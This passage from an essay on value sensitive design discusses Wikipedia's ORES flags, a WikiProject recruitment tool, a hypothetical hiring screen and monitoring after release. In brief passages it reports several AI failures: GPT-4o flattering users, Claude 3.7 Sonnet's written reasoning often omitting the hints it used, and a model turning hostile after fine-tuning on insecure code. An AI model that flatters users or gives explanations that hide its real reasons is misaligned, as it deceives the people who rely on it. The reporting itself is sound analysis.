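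TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared ORES's predictions with volunteers' labels and found that the model was biased in the same direction. It overestimated the damage done by unregistered editors and, to a lesser extent, by registered editors without a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile), which newcomers often lack. One might expect flags from such a model to worsen moderators' treatment of these editors.

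The researchers had hoped to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES, but the rate at which moderators undo edits varied too much over time. They instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares edits that score just above a cut-off with edits that score just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, except that those above the cut-off are flagged. If moderators undo, or "revert", the flagged edits much more often, the flag is probably the reason. The study covered 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020 and used only edits that scored within 0.03 of a cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1. An edit counted as reverted if somebody other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

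| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the cut-off | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Registered, without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The yellow flag cut the gap between unregistered and registered editors from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9, and the orange flag cut it from 18 to 5.7. In a blog post also called *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis suggests that the gaps narrowed because moderators were already watching unregistered editors closely. The flags therefore added little information about those editors but drew attention to damage by registered editors that moderators would otherwise have missed.

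The study also measured mistakes by counting how often a third editor undid a revert. When moderators reverted unregistered editors, the share of reverts later undone was slightly lower for flagged edits, falling from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange cut-off and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. Moderators may have made fewer mistakes, but a flag could also have discouraged third editors from objecting, and bad reverts that nobody noticed would not be counted.

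Other results were less encouraging. The yellow flag widened the gap between editors with and without user pages from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The red flag had a somewhat stronger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones, although this result is less reliable because bots automatically revert edits at that level.

Even the favourable results do not show that unregistered editors were better off. The gap narrowed because moderators reverted both groups more often, with a larger increase for registered editors. The study also compares edits with the same biased score. If ORES overestimates the damage from unregistered editors, their edits are on average better than registered editors' edits with the same score, so reverting both equally often would still be unfair. The bias also pushes some good edits over the cut-off, and comparing edits on either side of it cannot measure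 that harm. In van de Poel's terms, the model did not embody fairness to unregistered editors, but the combination of model, interface and moderators realised some of it near two of the cut-offs.

In *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, Wang and Zhu (2022) carried out a similar analysis of about four million edits from 17 language editions. They too found that the yellow flag affected unregistered editors less than registered ones, but found no such difference for the orange and red flags. The yellow flag narrowed the gap between the two groups in small editions (fewer than 100,000 new edits a month), widened it in medium-sized ones, and had no detectable effect on it in large ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that ORES may perform differently for the two groups in editions of different sizes, because each language has its own training data and features.

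The studies disagree much more about how strongly flags affect moderators. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated that a yellow flag multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4. Wang and Zhu estimated about 1.02, which is almost no effect, and they do not explain the difference in the body of their paper. One possible reason is that Wikipedia changed its cut-offs over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues worked out which cut-off applied to each edit, whereas Wang and Zhu's model has a single cut-off for each flag and edition. If some of these were wrong for part of the period, the effect would look smaller than it was. But a very large effect is also surprising, because moderators don't see yellow flags unless they turn them on. The second study did not replicate the size of the effect, though TeBlunthuis describes it as replicating much of the first. Together, the two studies support the modest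 conclusion that flags from a biased model can make some decisions less biased in some communities.

The method is useful to anyone whose product has a cut-off, because it needs no deliberate experiment on users. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied a version of it to 412 million Facebook comments to measure how automated moderation affected people's later behaviour. The method also exposes a problem with cut-offs, since two nearly identical edits can receive very different treatment. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore question whether moderation tools should use cut-offs. They point to Huggle, which lists edits in order of likely damage so that moderators can start with the worst.

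### A guide for engineers who have noticed a problem

An engineer who finds a bias like the one in ORES has to choose among many published remedies, each of which may work only for certain data or at a certain stage. Boyd used VSD to build an online guide that helps engineers find a suitable one.

In the conceptual investigation, Boyd identified engineers, their managers and their teachers as the direct stakeholders. The indirect stakeholders included the people in the training data and those whom the finished models would judge. Boyd gave priority to reducing the risks to these groups because they have the least power. But engineers would not use the guide unless it was convenient, so one working definition of usability was that it should disrupt their existing habits as little as possible. The guide would offer several definitions of fairness and let engineers choose.

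The empirical investigation involved 23 engineers. Some described how they look for help with ethical problems, while others searched for a way to deal with unbalanced face data, either on their own or with an existing fairness toolkit. Three tried an early draft of the guide. They wanted to know what a technique required before learning how it worked, and one compared this to checking the ingredients before starting a recipe. Another spent seven minutes on a paper trying to work out whether its technique changed the training data or the finished model's output.

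Boyd turned these findings into five filters: the engineer's objective, the stage of development, the type of data, the field of machine learning and the ethical concern. Each technique has a page that lists its requirements, summarises the procedure and links to papers and any available code. A professional programmer built the guide and helped reword the filters in language engineers would recognise.

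Two engineers and two researchers in technology ethics then commented on the guide. Boyd made four changes in response, all to the search page, such as showing the number of results. Comments from four people can show that a page is confusing, but not whether engineers who use the guide choose better techniques or build fairer models.

Boyd has stronger evidence for a simpler aid, a datasheet that explains where a dataset came from and what its limits are. Eleven of the engineers who worked with the face photographs received one, and ten of them read it. They were more likely to raise an ethical problem unprompted than engineers without a datasheet, only four of whom did so. One engineer joked while reading the datasheet until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel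 uncomfortable". Noticing a problem in an exercise is easier than acting on it at work. Asking engineers directly may also work about as well as giving them a datasheet, because nearly all of them could name a problem when Boyd asked.

### What a team can change in a supplied model

If the retailer builds its hiring screen on another company's general-purpose model, it can write the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, design the interface and, if the supplier allows it, train the model further on its own examples. Yurrita and colleagues distinguish external audits, in which outsiders see only a model's outputs, from assessments throughout development, which let a team intervene early. The retailer can do little more than an external audit of the supplier's model, but it can assess its own additions as it makes them.

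Instructions are the easiest of these to change. The retailer could tell the model to ignore gaps in employment, but the model might not comply. To find out, the team could write 200 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a gap and compare the scores. It should also check behaviour that the instruction was not meant to affect. xAI's explanation for Grok's hate speech in July 2025 suggests that a few lines of instructions can greatly change how a model behaves.

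Further training, or fine-tuning, can change the model more thoroughly, but its side effects are harder to predict. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A model fine-tuned on examples that made clear the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class did not do this. The retailer's past hiring decisions are much less extreme, but they could also teach a model more than the retailer intended, so the team should repeat all its tests after fine-tuning, not only those about hiring.

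Filters can remove names and photographs before the model reads an application, although the remaining facts may still reveal an applicant's sex. They can also stop some unacceptable answers from reaching a recruiter. The supplier probably has its own safeguards, but these may not cover everything the retailer's stakeholders care about. Fiannaca (2022), in *Beyond Safety*, warns that focusing only on preventing harm can crowd out other values and recommends VSD for that reason. For example, a supplier's safeguards might block an insulting rejection letter but allow one that is cold and useless.

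The retailer can also ask the model to explain its scores, but a plausible explanation may not be the real one. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a model used them to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but before sending an applicant an explanation, the retailer should still change the fact it cites and see whether the score moves.

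The retailer has full control over the interface, so it could hide the score until a recruiter has read the CV, or add some low-scoring applications to the pile without marking them. Both would take up more of recruiters' time. If the paired CVs still receive different scores after all these changes, the retailer can try another supplier, or use the model only to summarise applications and leave the ranking to recruiters. It would then have to test the summaries for the same bias.

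## One full cycle in a recruitment tool for Wikipedia projects

The retailer's hiring screen is invented, but a real recruitment tool on Wikipedia went through a full cycle of value sensitive design. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports nine months of work on a program that suggested new members for WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of one topic, such as military history or video games. The program is primitive by current standards but unusually well documented. The team published its survey findings and formulas, the users' complaints, the changes it made and the results, including the disappointing ones.

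WikiProjects were short of people. Their number had peaked at about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members. A project can give newcomers advice, a list of tasks and some protection from having their work undone by other editors. About 38,600 people registered as editors in an average month, far too many for a project's organisers to look through by hand.

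### Five steps and three investigations

The team followed value-sensitive algorithm design (VSAD), which has five steps. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, retell the case and explain that these steps combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, but they do not match each step to a type. One reasonable matching is this:

| Step | What the team did | Investigation |
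|---|---|---|
| 1 Understand the stakeholders | Reviewed earlier research and surveyed project members | Conceptual and empirical |
| 2 Choose algorithms and build prototypes | Wrote four ranking formulas and a page to show the results | Technical |
| 3 Decide how to work with the community | Published its plans and let organisers sign up | Preparation for empirical work |
| 4 Release, collect feedback and revise | Sent out four batches of suggestions and changed the program after the first two | Technical and empirical |
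| 5 Evaluate | Measured acceptance, accuracy and impact | Mostly empirical |

The third step has no obvious counterpart in ordinary VSD, but the team needed it because of Wikipedia's history. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation released Media Viewer, a new way of displaying pictures, with defects that hid who had made a picture and how others could use it. The Foundation and the volunteers then quarrelled over who should decide on such changes, which badly damaged trust between them. In 2017 the volunteers added a rule that researchers could lose their editing rights for disruptive research. Zhu and colleagues therefore posted their plan on Wikipedia's discussion boards before they began, and gave suggestions only to organisers who had asked for them.

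The fifth step is broader than the usual check of a model's accuracy, because Zhu and colleagues think a single prediction target leaves out much of what matters. They also wanted to know whether the community accepted the tool and whether it helped newcomers.

### What each group wanted

The team identified three stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. The organisers were direct stakeholders, while the newcomers were indirect ones, at least at first, because the program ranked them but they did not use it or know about it.

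To learn what organisers wanted, the team posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Twenty-nine of them explicitly said they were interested in recruiting. For the other two stakeholders, the team relied on published research. This was a reasonable shortcut because researchers had already studied Wikipedia's newcomers at length, but it meant that the people the program would assess had no direct say in its first version.

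The survey and the literature revealed two trade-offs, one of them over whom to recruit. Organisers tended to want people who already knew Wikipedia's customs, and one wrote that these editors "make the best targets for outreach". But Wikipedia as a whole was losing new editors and needed to keep more of them. Beginners also have the most to gain from a project, because they need somebody to show them how things work.

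The other trade-off was about how to tell whether a newcomer would fit in. An earlier analysis of more than a thousand WikiProjects over 15 years had found that newcomers did well if they shared a project's interests or already knew some of its members. Some organisers trusted only shared interests, and one from the military history project wrote that contact with its members was not enough. The disagreement was more between some organisers and the research than between groups. Chen and Zhu later described organisers as valuing personal connections too, however.

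Organisers wanted to choose whom to invite, although the program could have sent invitations by itself. One said the aim was to help editors, "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". Organisers also asked to see each candidate's editing record and why the program had suggested them.

### Three rules for disagreement

The team used three rules to turn these views into a design:

- It dropped any option to which some stakeholders strongly objected, so the program would not send invitations.
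- It favoured options that some stakeholders liked and nobody strongly opposed. GroupLens, the research lab behind the project, gives the example of brand-new editors, whom the team included for Wikipedia's sake although organisers were not keen on them.
- Where preferences varied, it built several versions and released them side by side, which it called parallel prototyping.

The first two rules adapt the value dams and flows method but omit its percentage threshold. Zhu and colleagues quote objections to automatic invitations but give no count, so it is unclear how many people had to object for the invitations to be ruled out.

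Parallel prototyping lets a team postpone a debate until it has results to discuss. It suited this case because one list can contain candidates from several rankings. Many value conflicts do not allow options to be combined in this way. A tax office could test two definitions of fairness in a trial, but it would eventually have to decide which taxpayers to inspect.

### Four ways to rank a newcomer

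To be a candidate, an editor had to have made at least five edits in the previous month and fewer than 1,000 in total. The team left out anyone who had edited a WikiProject's own page, since they already knew such groups existed. It called candidates with fewer than 100 edits "inexperienced newcomers" and the rest "experienced newcomers".

The program then ranked the candidates for each project in four ways, two based on interests and two on relationships:

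- The rule-based ranking counted a candidate's recent edits to articles on the project's topic.
- The category-based ranking described each candidate and each project by 12 numbers, one for each of Wikipedia's broadest subject categories, and looked for similar profiles.
- The bonds-based ranking counted the edits a candidate had made to the personal discussion pages of current members.
- The co-edit-based ranking looked for candidates who had edited the same articles as current members.

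Counting shared articles alone would make a member who had edited tens of thousands of articles look similar to almost everybody. The co-edit ranking therefore used this formula:

similarity = shared articles / (√candidate's articles × √member's articles)

If a candidate has edited 25 articles, a member has edited 400, and they have 10 in common, the similarity is 10/(5 × 20), or 0.1. If the member had edited 10,000 articles, the same overlap would give only 0.02.

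The program ranked experienced and inexperienced newcomers separately. A combined ranking would have placed beginners lower, because someone with 60 edits in total cannot compete with someone who has made 150 on the project's topic alone. The separate rankings built Wikipedia's interest in beginners into the design in a way that anyone could check.

None of the four rankings came from a trained model. The team wrote the formulas itself, drawing on earlier research, so when organisers complained, it could change a number and predict the effect fairly well. A team that retrains a neural network after a complaint can't be as sure of the result. The case is therefore better evidence about how to run the cycle than about how well the cycle works on trained models.

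### What changed between batches

Over six months, the team sent organisers four batches of suggestions. Each list named about 12 editors in a sortable table, with the date of each editor's first edit, their total edits and a reason for the suggestion. Every batch included a short survey.

After the first batch, the team rewrote the reasons. The original ones came from the research behind each ranking. The reason given for the bonds-based ranking, for example, was that such editors were likely to stay with a project. Organisers did not find this helpful and wanted to know what a particular person could contribute. The new reasons were much more concrete. A sample table that Chen and Zhu reproduce, with superheroes in place of real editors, shows that Hulk made 77 of his 187 edits to articles within the project's scope.

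Organisers also noticed that some suggested editors had records of vandalism, so the team added a filter to remove anyone Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. Warnings are less reliable evidence of vandalism than blocks or bans, since well-meaning beginners receive them too. Aaron Halfaker, a co-author, had kept warnings out of ORES for a related reason. The two decisions may be consistent, because a missed invitation does less harm than a wrongly deleted edit. Still, the filter probably excluded some of the beginners the separate rankings were meant to help, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many people it removed.

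Third, the team withdrew the category-based and bonds-based rankings, because some organisers could not understand the logic behind them. After the second batch, it brought back the category-based ranking with a new explanation. It also raised the thresholds. The rule-based ranking, for instance, now required at least five edits on the project's topic in the previous month, up from one. Zhu and colleagues do not mention bringing back the bonds-based ranking.

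Organisers noticed the improvement. In the *WikiProject report* (2017) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, a member of a project on women's biographies recalled that the early lists were "rather difficult to interpret" and included many people who had written about women for years and obviously did not want to join. Later versions gave more information about each person's interests.

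All the changes the team lists came from organisers' complaints, although it also heard from newcomers. The bonds-based ranking was the most direct test of whether personal connections matter, and the team withdrew it because organisers found it confusing. That may have been sensible, since organisers are unlikely to use a list they don't trust. But repeated feedback from one group will tend to move a system towards that group's view, even if the first version balanced the views of several.

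### Ratings and invitations

Twenty-six organisers from 39 projects signed up, and 16 of them, representing 18 projects, actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations, rated 229 of them for fit on a scale from 1 to 5, and sent 100 invitations.

| Ranking or group | Average rating | Reported invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit-based | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based | 2.36 | 16% |
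| Bonds-based | 2.33 | 22% |
| Experienced newcomers | 2.85 | 34% |
| Inexperienced newcomers | 2.88 | 32% |

The rule-based ranking, which was the simplest, did significantly better statistically than the other three. It was also the easiest to explain, which may have helped its ratings. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the bonds-based ranking seems to have appeared only in the first batch, when the explanations were poor and the lists still contained vandals, whereas the rule-based ranking ran throughout and benefited from every improvement. Ratings from the first batch alone would have been a better test. The category-based ranking was also limited by its 12 very broad categories. An expert on Roman temples and an expert on tank battles could both look like a good match for a project on history.

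The reported invitation rates need checking before anyone reuses them. Zhu and colleagues give an overall rate of 33%, but 100 invitations out of 385 recommendations is 26%, and 100 out of 229 ratings is 44%. The paper does not specify the denominator. They may have counted only the recommendations that organisers had rated, if about 75 of the invitations went to people in that group. The rates are probably still good enough to compare one ranking with another, but not to predict how many invitations a new list would produce.

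Organisers had said in the survey that they preferred experienced editors to beginners, yet they rated and invited the two groups almost equally. The beginners on the lists had already shown some interest in the topic, so they may have been more appealing than the beginners organisers had imagined when answering the survey. The team would have missed this if it had relied on the survey and left beginners out.

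The evidence that the community accepted the tool is weaker, consisting mainly of friendly comments. Three of the organisers' comments quoted in the paper had already appeared in The Signpost, where the researcher used them to attract more projects. One organiser called most of the suggestions "clueful", but the average rating for both groups of newcomers was slightly below the middle of the scale. More than half of the projects that signed up never actively used the tool, and the paper does not explore why.

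### What happened to the newcomers

To measure impact, the team compared the number of edits each newcomer made on the project's topic in the week before and the week after an invitation. It did the same for several other groups. Some editors had matched a project but received nothing. The team chose others at random to receive either a standard invitation or a note of thanks from the researcher. Edits fell in every group, by these amounts according to the study's statistical model:

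| Group | Experienced newcomers | Inexperienced newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched no project | 98% | 99% |
| Matched, received nothing | 62% | 82% |
| On an organiser's list, not invited | 67% | 91% |
| Invited by an organiser | 19% | 81% |
| Standard invitation from the researcher | 67% | 88% |
| Thanks from the researcher | 96% | 66% |

Experienced newcomers who were invited did 19% less work on the topic than in the week before, while those who received nothing did 62% less. Zhu and colleagues describe this difference of 43 percentage points as a 43% increase. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13 to 74 percentage points. Activity fell in both groups partly because the program favoured editors who had recently been busy with a topic, whose activity would be likely to drop anyway.

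The larger problem is that organisers decided whom to invite. They could open a candidate's discussion page with one click and pick the most committed people, who would probably have carried on anyway. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and judging by their figures, it could explain much of the difference. If invitations did nothing and organisers merely picked well, the invited editors would do better than the group that received nothing, the rest of the list would do worse, and the list as a whole would do about the same. Depending on which invitation rate is correct, experienced newcomers on the lists made on average 45% to 49% as many edits as before, compared with 38% for those who received nothing. The gap is modest, and the people on the lists were the program's top candidates, so they might have done slightly better than the other group even if nobody had been invited.

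The researcher's own messages avoid this problem because the team chose the recipients at random. Neither the invitation nor the thanks had a statistically significant effect on either group. Organisers' invitations may still have had an effect, because most organisers wrote their own text and some went on to help the people who joined. One new member of a project about Chicago said this help kept the work from feeling lonely. The researcher did not answer newcomers who replied with questions, because the study's protocol did not provide for it. Zhu and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which organisers would mark everyone they wanted to invite and the researchers would then decide at random what each person received.

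An organiser's invitation made no detectable difference for inexperienced newcomers. One replied that they could not help because they could not find the project's page. In van de Poel's terms, the separate rankings embodied a concern for beginners, and organisers did invite them, but the benefit to Wikipedia that justified including them was not realised. The researchers suspect that these editors had too much left to learn, and suggest sending them first to the Teahouse, a friendly help page for beginners. Showing a draft invitation to a few beginners in the first step would have taken little effort and might have exposed the problem.

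The team also found no sign that invited editors neglected the rest of Wikipedia, and concluded that the extra work on projects did not reduce their work on other articles. The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. For experienced newcomers, the confidence interval for the effect on other edits runs from 97 percentage points below the comparison group to 204 above it, so the study could easily have missed a serious drop in those edits.

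### Costs and unsolved problems

Zhu and colleagues accept that VSAD may take more work than ordinary machine learning, because a team has to find stakeholders, collect their views and keep them involved. Nine months of work led to 100 invitations, although much of that time presumably went into the experiment. The researchers think the method suits problems without a clear right answer, such as whether a person will fit into a group, and leave open whether it would work for other problems.

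They also name several problems the project did not solve. People cannot give useful feedback on an algorithm they do not understand, as the two withdrawn rankings showed. Even clear feedback is hard to turn into a change to the algorithm. An organiser can say that a candidate is obviously not interested, but an engineer cannot tell from this which number in which formula to adjust.

*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) proposes a way to avoid this second problem. Engineers train a family of models that balance the objectives differently, then let designers and users explore the results in an interactive display. They can narrow the choice to models that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model in the family does better on one objective without doing worse on another. People can then choose a model by comparing consequences, without having to suggest technical changes. They still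 have to agree on a choice, and the display will not include objectives that nobody has managed to measure.

Agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of people grows. Sixteen organisers could each write to the researcher, but a tool that predicts reoffending affects far more people than any team can talk to. Personal settings would not solve this, because a court cannot give each defendant a preferred algorithm. Zhu and colleagues have no method for combining so many views, or for weighing the views of people who take part in only some stages. They add that companies and government agencies may deliberately hide how their algorithms make decisions, and think legislation will be needed to address this.

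### Later use of the method and the tool

VSAD has outlasted the recruitment tool. Smith and colleagues adopted it for their interviews about ORES, and Robertson and colleagues discussed it in their study of school places. More recent work on AI for sensitive personal matters, including *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) and the prayer study by Kwon and colleagues, cites it as background. None of these four projects repeated the full sequence from survey to release, revision and measured impact.

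There is little sign that Wikipedia kept the tool. *WikiProject recommender service*, a request for software to connect editors with projects, was still open on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task list, in May 2026, and nobody had assigned it a priority.

The Wikimedia Foundation has built a similar tool for people who run editing events and WikiProjects. *Promoting events and WikiProjects* (2025) introduces Invitation Lists, which takes up to 300 articles chosen by an organiser and ranks the people who have edited them. The announcement does not mention the 2018 study, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Organisers again decide whom to invite, and a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator explains that they review the list and apply their own criteria. Editors can opt out of appearing on the lists, a choice that Zhu and colleagues do not describe offering to newcomers. But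 the score takes account of a person's total number of edits across Wikipedia, and the announcement describes no separate ranking for beginners, so they may end up near the bottom.

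## Repeating the cycle after release

The team behind Wikipedia's recruitment tool revised its program between batches and stopped when the study ended. Most products have no planned end point. A hiring screen, for example, may stay in use for years while its applicants, its model and people's expectations change.

In VSD, iteration means that a finding in one investigation reopens another. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of a team that tests a prototype with users, discovers a value tension it had missed, and returns to its conceptual work. The team can revise that work without starting over. The cookie team, for instance, added one condition to its definition of consent and kept the other five.

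VSD's cycle of investigations can also be repeated after release, but VSD's founders wrote mostly about design. In *Digital platforms and responsible innovation* (2020), de Reuver, van Wynsberghe and colleagues point out that a 2006 list of VSD's essential features leaves out work over a product's whole life, and that Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book never explicitly discusses it.

### Four phases, the last of them open-ended

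Umbrello and van de Poel organise VSD for AI into four phases that a team can repeat:

- **Context analysis.** The team studies the setting and the people in it, mainly through empirical work. It can start from a technology, a value or a place of use.
- **Value identification.** The team decides which values the design ought to uphold. Stakeholders' views inform this decision, but the team has to make a moral judgement and define the values it chooses.
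- **Design requirements.** The team turns those values into criteria and constraints, for example with a value hierarchy.
- **Prototyping.** The team builds the system and tests its effects on people's behaviour as well as its technical performance.

They extend the fourth phase over the system's entire life, so a released product is still, in a sense, a prototype. A new round begins if the product fails to achieve an intended value, or if a side effect involves a value nobody had considered.

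Their main reason is that a learning system can "disembody" a value by adapting so that proper use no longer promotes or respects that value. Suppose a tax office inspects 500 declarations in each of two districts where fraud is equally common, at 5%. By chance, officials find 30 frauds in the first district and 20 in the second. If the system divides the next year's 1,000 inspections in proportion to confirmed fraud, it will send 600 to the first district and 400 to the second. Officials will then find about 30 and 20 frauds again, which seems to confirm the split. The office treated the districts equally at first, but now inspects one more than the other because of a chance difference in one year's results, even though no one changed a rule.

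Designers can limit how far a system adapts, for instance by fixing the number of inspections in each district. Otherwise they have to monitor it and redesign it when necessary.

### What should start a new round

Umbrello and van de Poel do not specify who should monitor what, or how bad a result has to be before the team acts. For the retailer's hiring screen, a workable plan might look like this:

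| Value | What to monitor | What triggers a new round | Who decides | What reopens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Suitable people among randomly chosen low scorers, by group | A gap above the agreed limit in two successive checks | A manager outside the engineering team | Technical |
| Explicability | Whether scores move when an engineer changes the fact an explanation cites | No movement in more than 5% of tests | The lead engineer | Technical |
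| Courtesy | Complaints, and the time applicants wait for an answer | Three similar complaints in a month | The head of recruitment | Empirical |
| Privacy | Which data the screen uses, and why | Any new use | The data protection officer | Conceptual |
| Anything else | Complaints that fit none of these values | One serious complaint | A panel that includes past applicants | Conceptual |

If the retailer tracks 20 independent measures and each crosses its limit by chance in 5% of months, about 64% of months will bring at least one false alarm, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. Raising an alarm only when the same measure crosses its limit two months in a row cuts this to about 5%, but a real fault then runs for at least another month. That delay is tolerable for a slow drift in scores, but one confirmed case of serious harm should be enough to raise an alarm.

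Complaints are a poor guide to fairness, because rejected applicants rarely know how the screen treated anyone else. A month with few complaints may only mean that people have given up. The plan therefore relies on reading a random sample of low-scoring applications. A single sample of 100 will contain too few suitable people to compare groups, so the retailer would have to combine several hiring rounds and might need a year to detect a moderate bias.

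Who decides matters at least as much as the limits. De Reuver and colleagues warn that a design team may be too close to its product to notice unintended consequences, and they want trained ethicists involved throughout the product's life. A manager with a launch deadline will probably overrule an ethicist who can only advise, so someone involved in the decision also needs the authority to withdraw a version.

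### Finding out what changed

Four things can set off the same alarm: new data, retraining, a supplier's update, or a change in what people value. To tell them apart, the retailer can keep a fixed set of test applications that it never uses for training, and run the model on them every month. If the test scores stay the same while results for real applicants get worse, the applicants have probably changed. If the scores change just after the retailer retrains the model, retraining is the likely cause. If they change when the retailer has done nothing, it should ask its supplier about updates. If every measurement looks normal but complaints are rising, people may now expect something different. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so the team should run each test several times.

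New data can affect a system even when its rules stay the same, as Uber's rating system shows. Drivers and passengers rate each other anonymously, without having to give a reason, and Uber uses past ratings when it assigns work. A driver who gets a low rating from a prejudiced passenger can therefore lose later rides. De Reuver and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Hanrahan and others in which drivers suspected this was happening, and some avoided certain areas or groups of passengers to protect their scores. We cannot tell from the drivers' suspicions how biased the ratings were, but this avoidance could itself have made the service less fair to passengers.

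Retraining caused a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It explained that the training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated tests and a trial with users had gone well. In VSD terms, the testers' concern was an empirical finding, but no rule required anyone to follow it up.

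The best evidence on supplier updates comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version answered 5% of sensitive questions, down from 21%, and its refusals were shorter and explained less. Only 10% of its programs ran exactly as delivered, down from 52%, largely because it put formatting marks around the code. A product that passed those refusals on to users would have become less courteous as soon as it switched to the new version. Customers can often stay on a fixed version for a while, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this mainly gives customers time for testing.

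### When people's values change

Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, criticise methods such as VSD for tending to assume that values stay the same once a team has identified them. They describe five kinds of change:

- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in the design of energy technology.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines after studies found that the noise could harm people living nearby.
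- Priorities shift. Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and later gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians.
- A value takes on a different meaning.
- The requirements under a value change. The European Union outlawed battery cages, so a cage that once met the rules on space for hens no longer does, even if nobody's idea of animal welfare has changed.

Google Glass, a pair of camera-equipped glasses introduced in 2013, shows how the meaning of a value can change. Google treated privacy as the wearer's control over personal data, but people nearby could not tell whether the wearer was filming them in a gym changing room or on a date. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, describe how people responded with new ideas of privacy, including the courtesy of not staring at strangers. They distinguish reinterpretations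 that stay with one product from those that spread to others. A company can respond to the first kind by correcting one working definition, but after the second it should also check its other products.

In a summary of the same paper, van de Poel (2022) says that people articulated explainability as a new value in response to the opacity of machine learning. A hiring team that finished its conceptual work before then would not have had explainability on its list of values.

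Some changes in values are temporary. Van de Poel and Kudina cite research suggesting that health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and democracy early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this shift partly reversed later. When values shift suddenly, a team would therefore do better to adjust a setting it can change back than to retrain a model.

A design also shouldn't follow every change in opinion. If recruiters came to care less about discrimination, the retailer would have no good reason to relax its limit. Van der Weij and colleagues restrict their advice to values that have moral reasons behind them, but the team must still decide which values those are. Surveys and text-analysis tools such as ValueMonitor, which traces values in written sources over time, can show that opinion has changed, but not whether the design should change too.

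### Releasing in stages

Umbrello and van de Poel advise teams to enlarge their trials step by step, as with a new drug. A team that does this has to decide how large each trial should be, because the size determines which harms the trial can reveal. If a product causes a certain harm once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 50 uses has about a 5% chance of showing it, a trial of 500 has a 39% chance, and a trial of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Each stage should therefore answer a different question. Fifty uses can show whether people understand the screen's explanations, but ruling out rare and serious errors takes thousands, with staff ready to correct the errors they find.

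A larger trial won't by itself reveal slow harms, such as a gradual narrowing of the range of people a company employs. Other effects appear only when many people use a product. For example, applicants start exchanging tips about a hiring screen once enough companies use it. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because developers often update a model between stages, while a drug stays chemically the same. After a substantial update, the results of earlier trials may no longer apply, and the team should repeat at least some of those trials.

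### Uses that nobody could foresee

De Reuver and colleagues think staged trials are not enough for digital platforms, which connect groups of users and let other companies add their own software. Designers can learn more about how people understand a value through further research before launch, but they cannot discover uses that people have not yet thought of. On eBay, for example, people have advertised their spouses or children for sale. People can also find unforeseen uses for a general-purpose AI model, and de Reuver and colleagues expect their approach to suit machine learning too.

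They add a fourth activity, reflexivity, to the three investigations. In it, the team asks whether the values it has chosen are still the right ones, whereas ordinary learning in VSD is about how a design can better support those values.

Uber illustrates the difference between serving a known value better and recognising a new one. To limit discrimination, it showed drivers a passenger's name only after they accepted a ride. But in a 2016 experiment in Boston, drivers cancelled on passengers with African American-sounding names more than twice as often as on those with white-sounding names, so the design had moved the discrimination to a later step. Uber could pursue the same value better by hiding names for longer. Women also reported assaults by drivers, and de Reuver and colleagues argue that neither freedom from bias nor safety fully covers this. The violence would be no more acceptable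 if men suffered it equally, yet part of what makes it wrong is that it targets women, so Uber needed to recognise a further value.

De Reuver and colleagues suggest a different method for each stage. During design, outsiders experiment in a "moral sandbox", an isolated copy of the platform where they can behave badly without hurting anyone. This continues until further rounds reveal few new problems. Selected users then try a beta version, and after launch the company watches for unexpected behaviour and adjusts its rules. De Reuver and colleagues admit that the benefit of sandboxing in Uber's case is somewhat speculative. People invited to a test may also be less inventive in misusing the platform than people with something to gain.

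Whether reflexivity needs to be a separate activity is debatable, because conceptual work can already add or redefine a value. The practical advantage of separating it is that the team schedules time to ask whether it is measuring the right things. Otherwise, a team could review its dashboard every month and keep every number within its limits without ever considering that question.

### Starting with a product already in use

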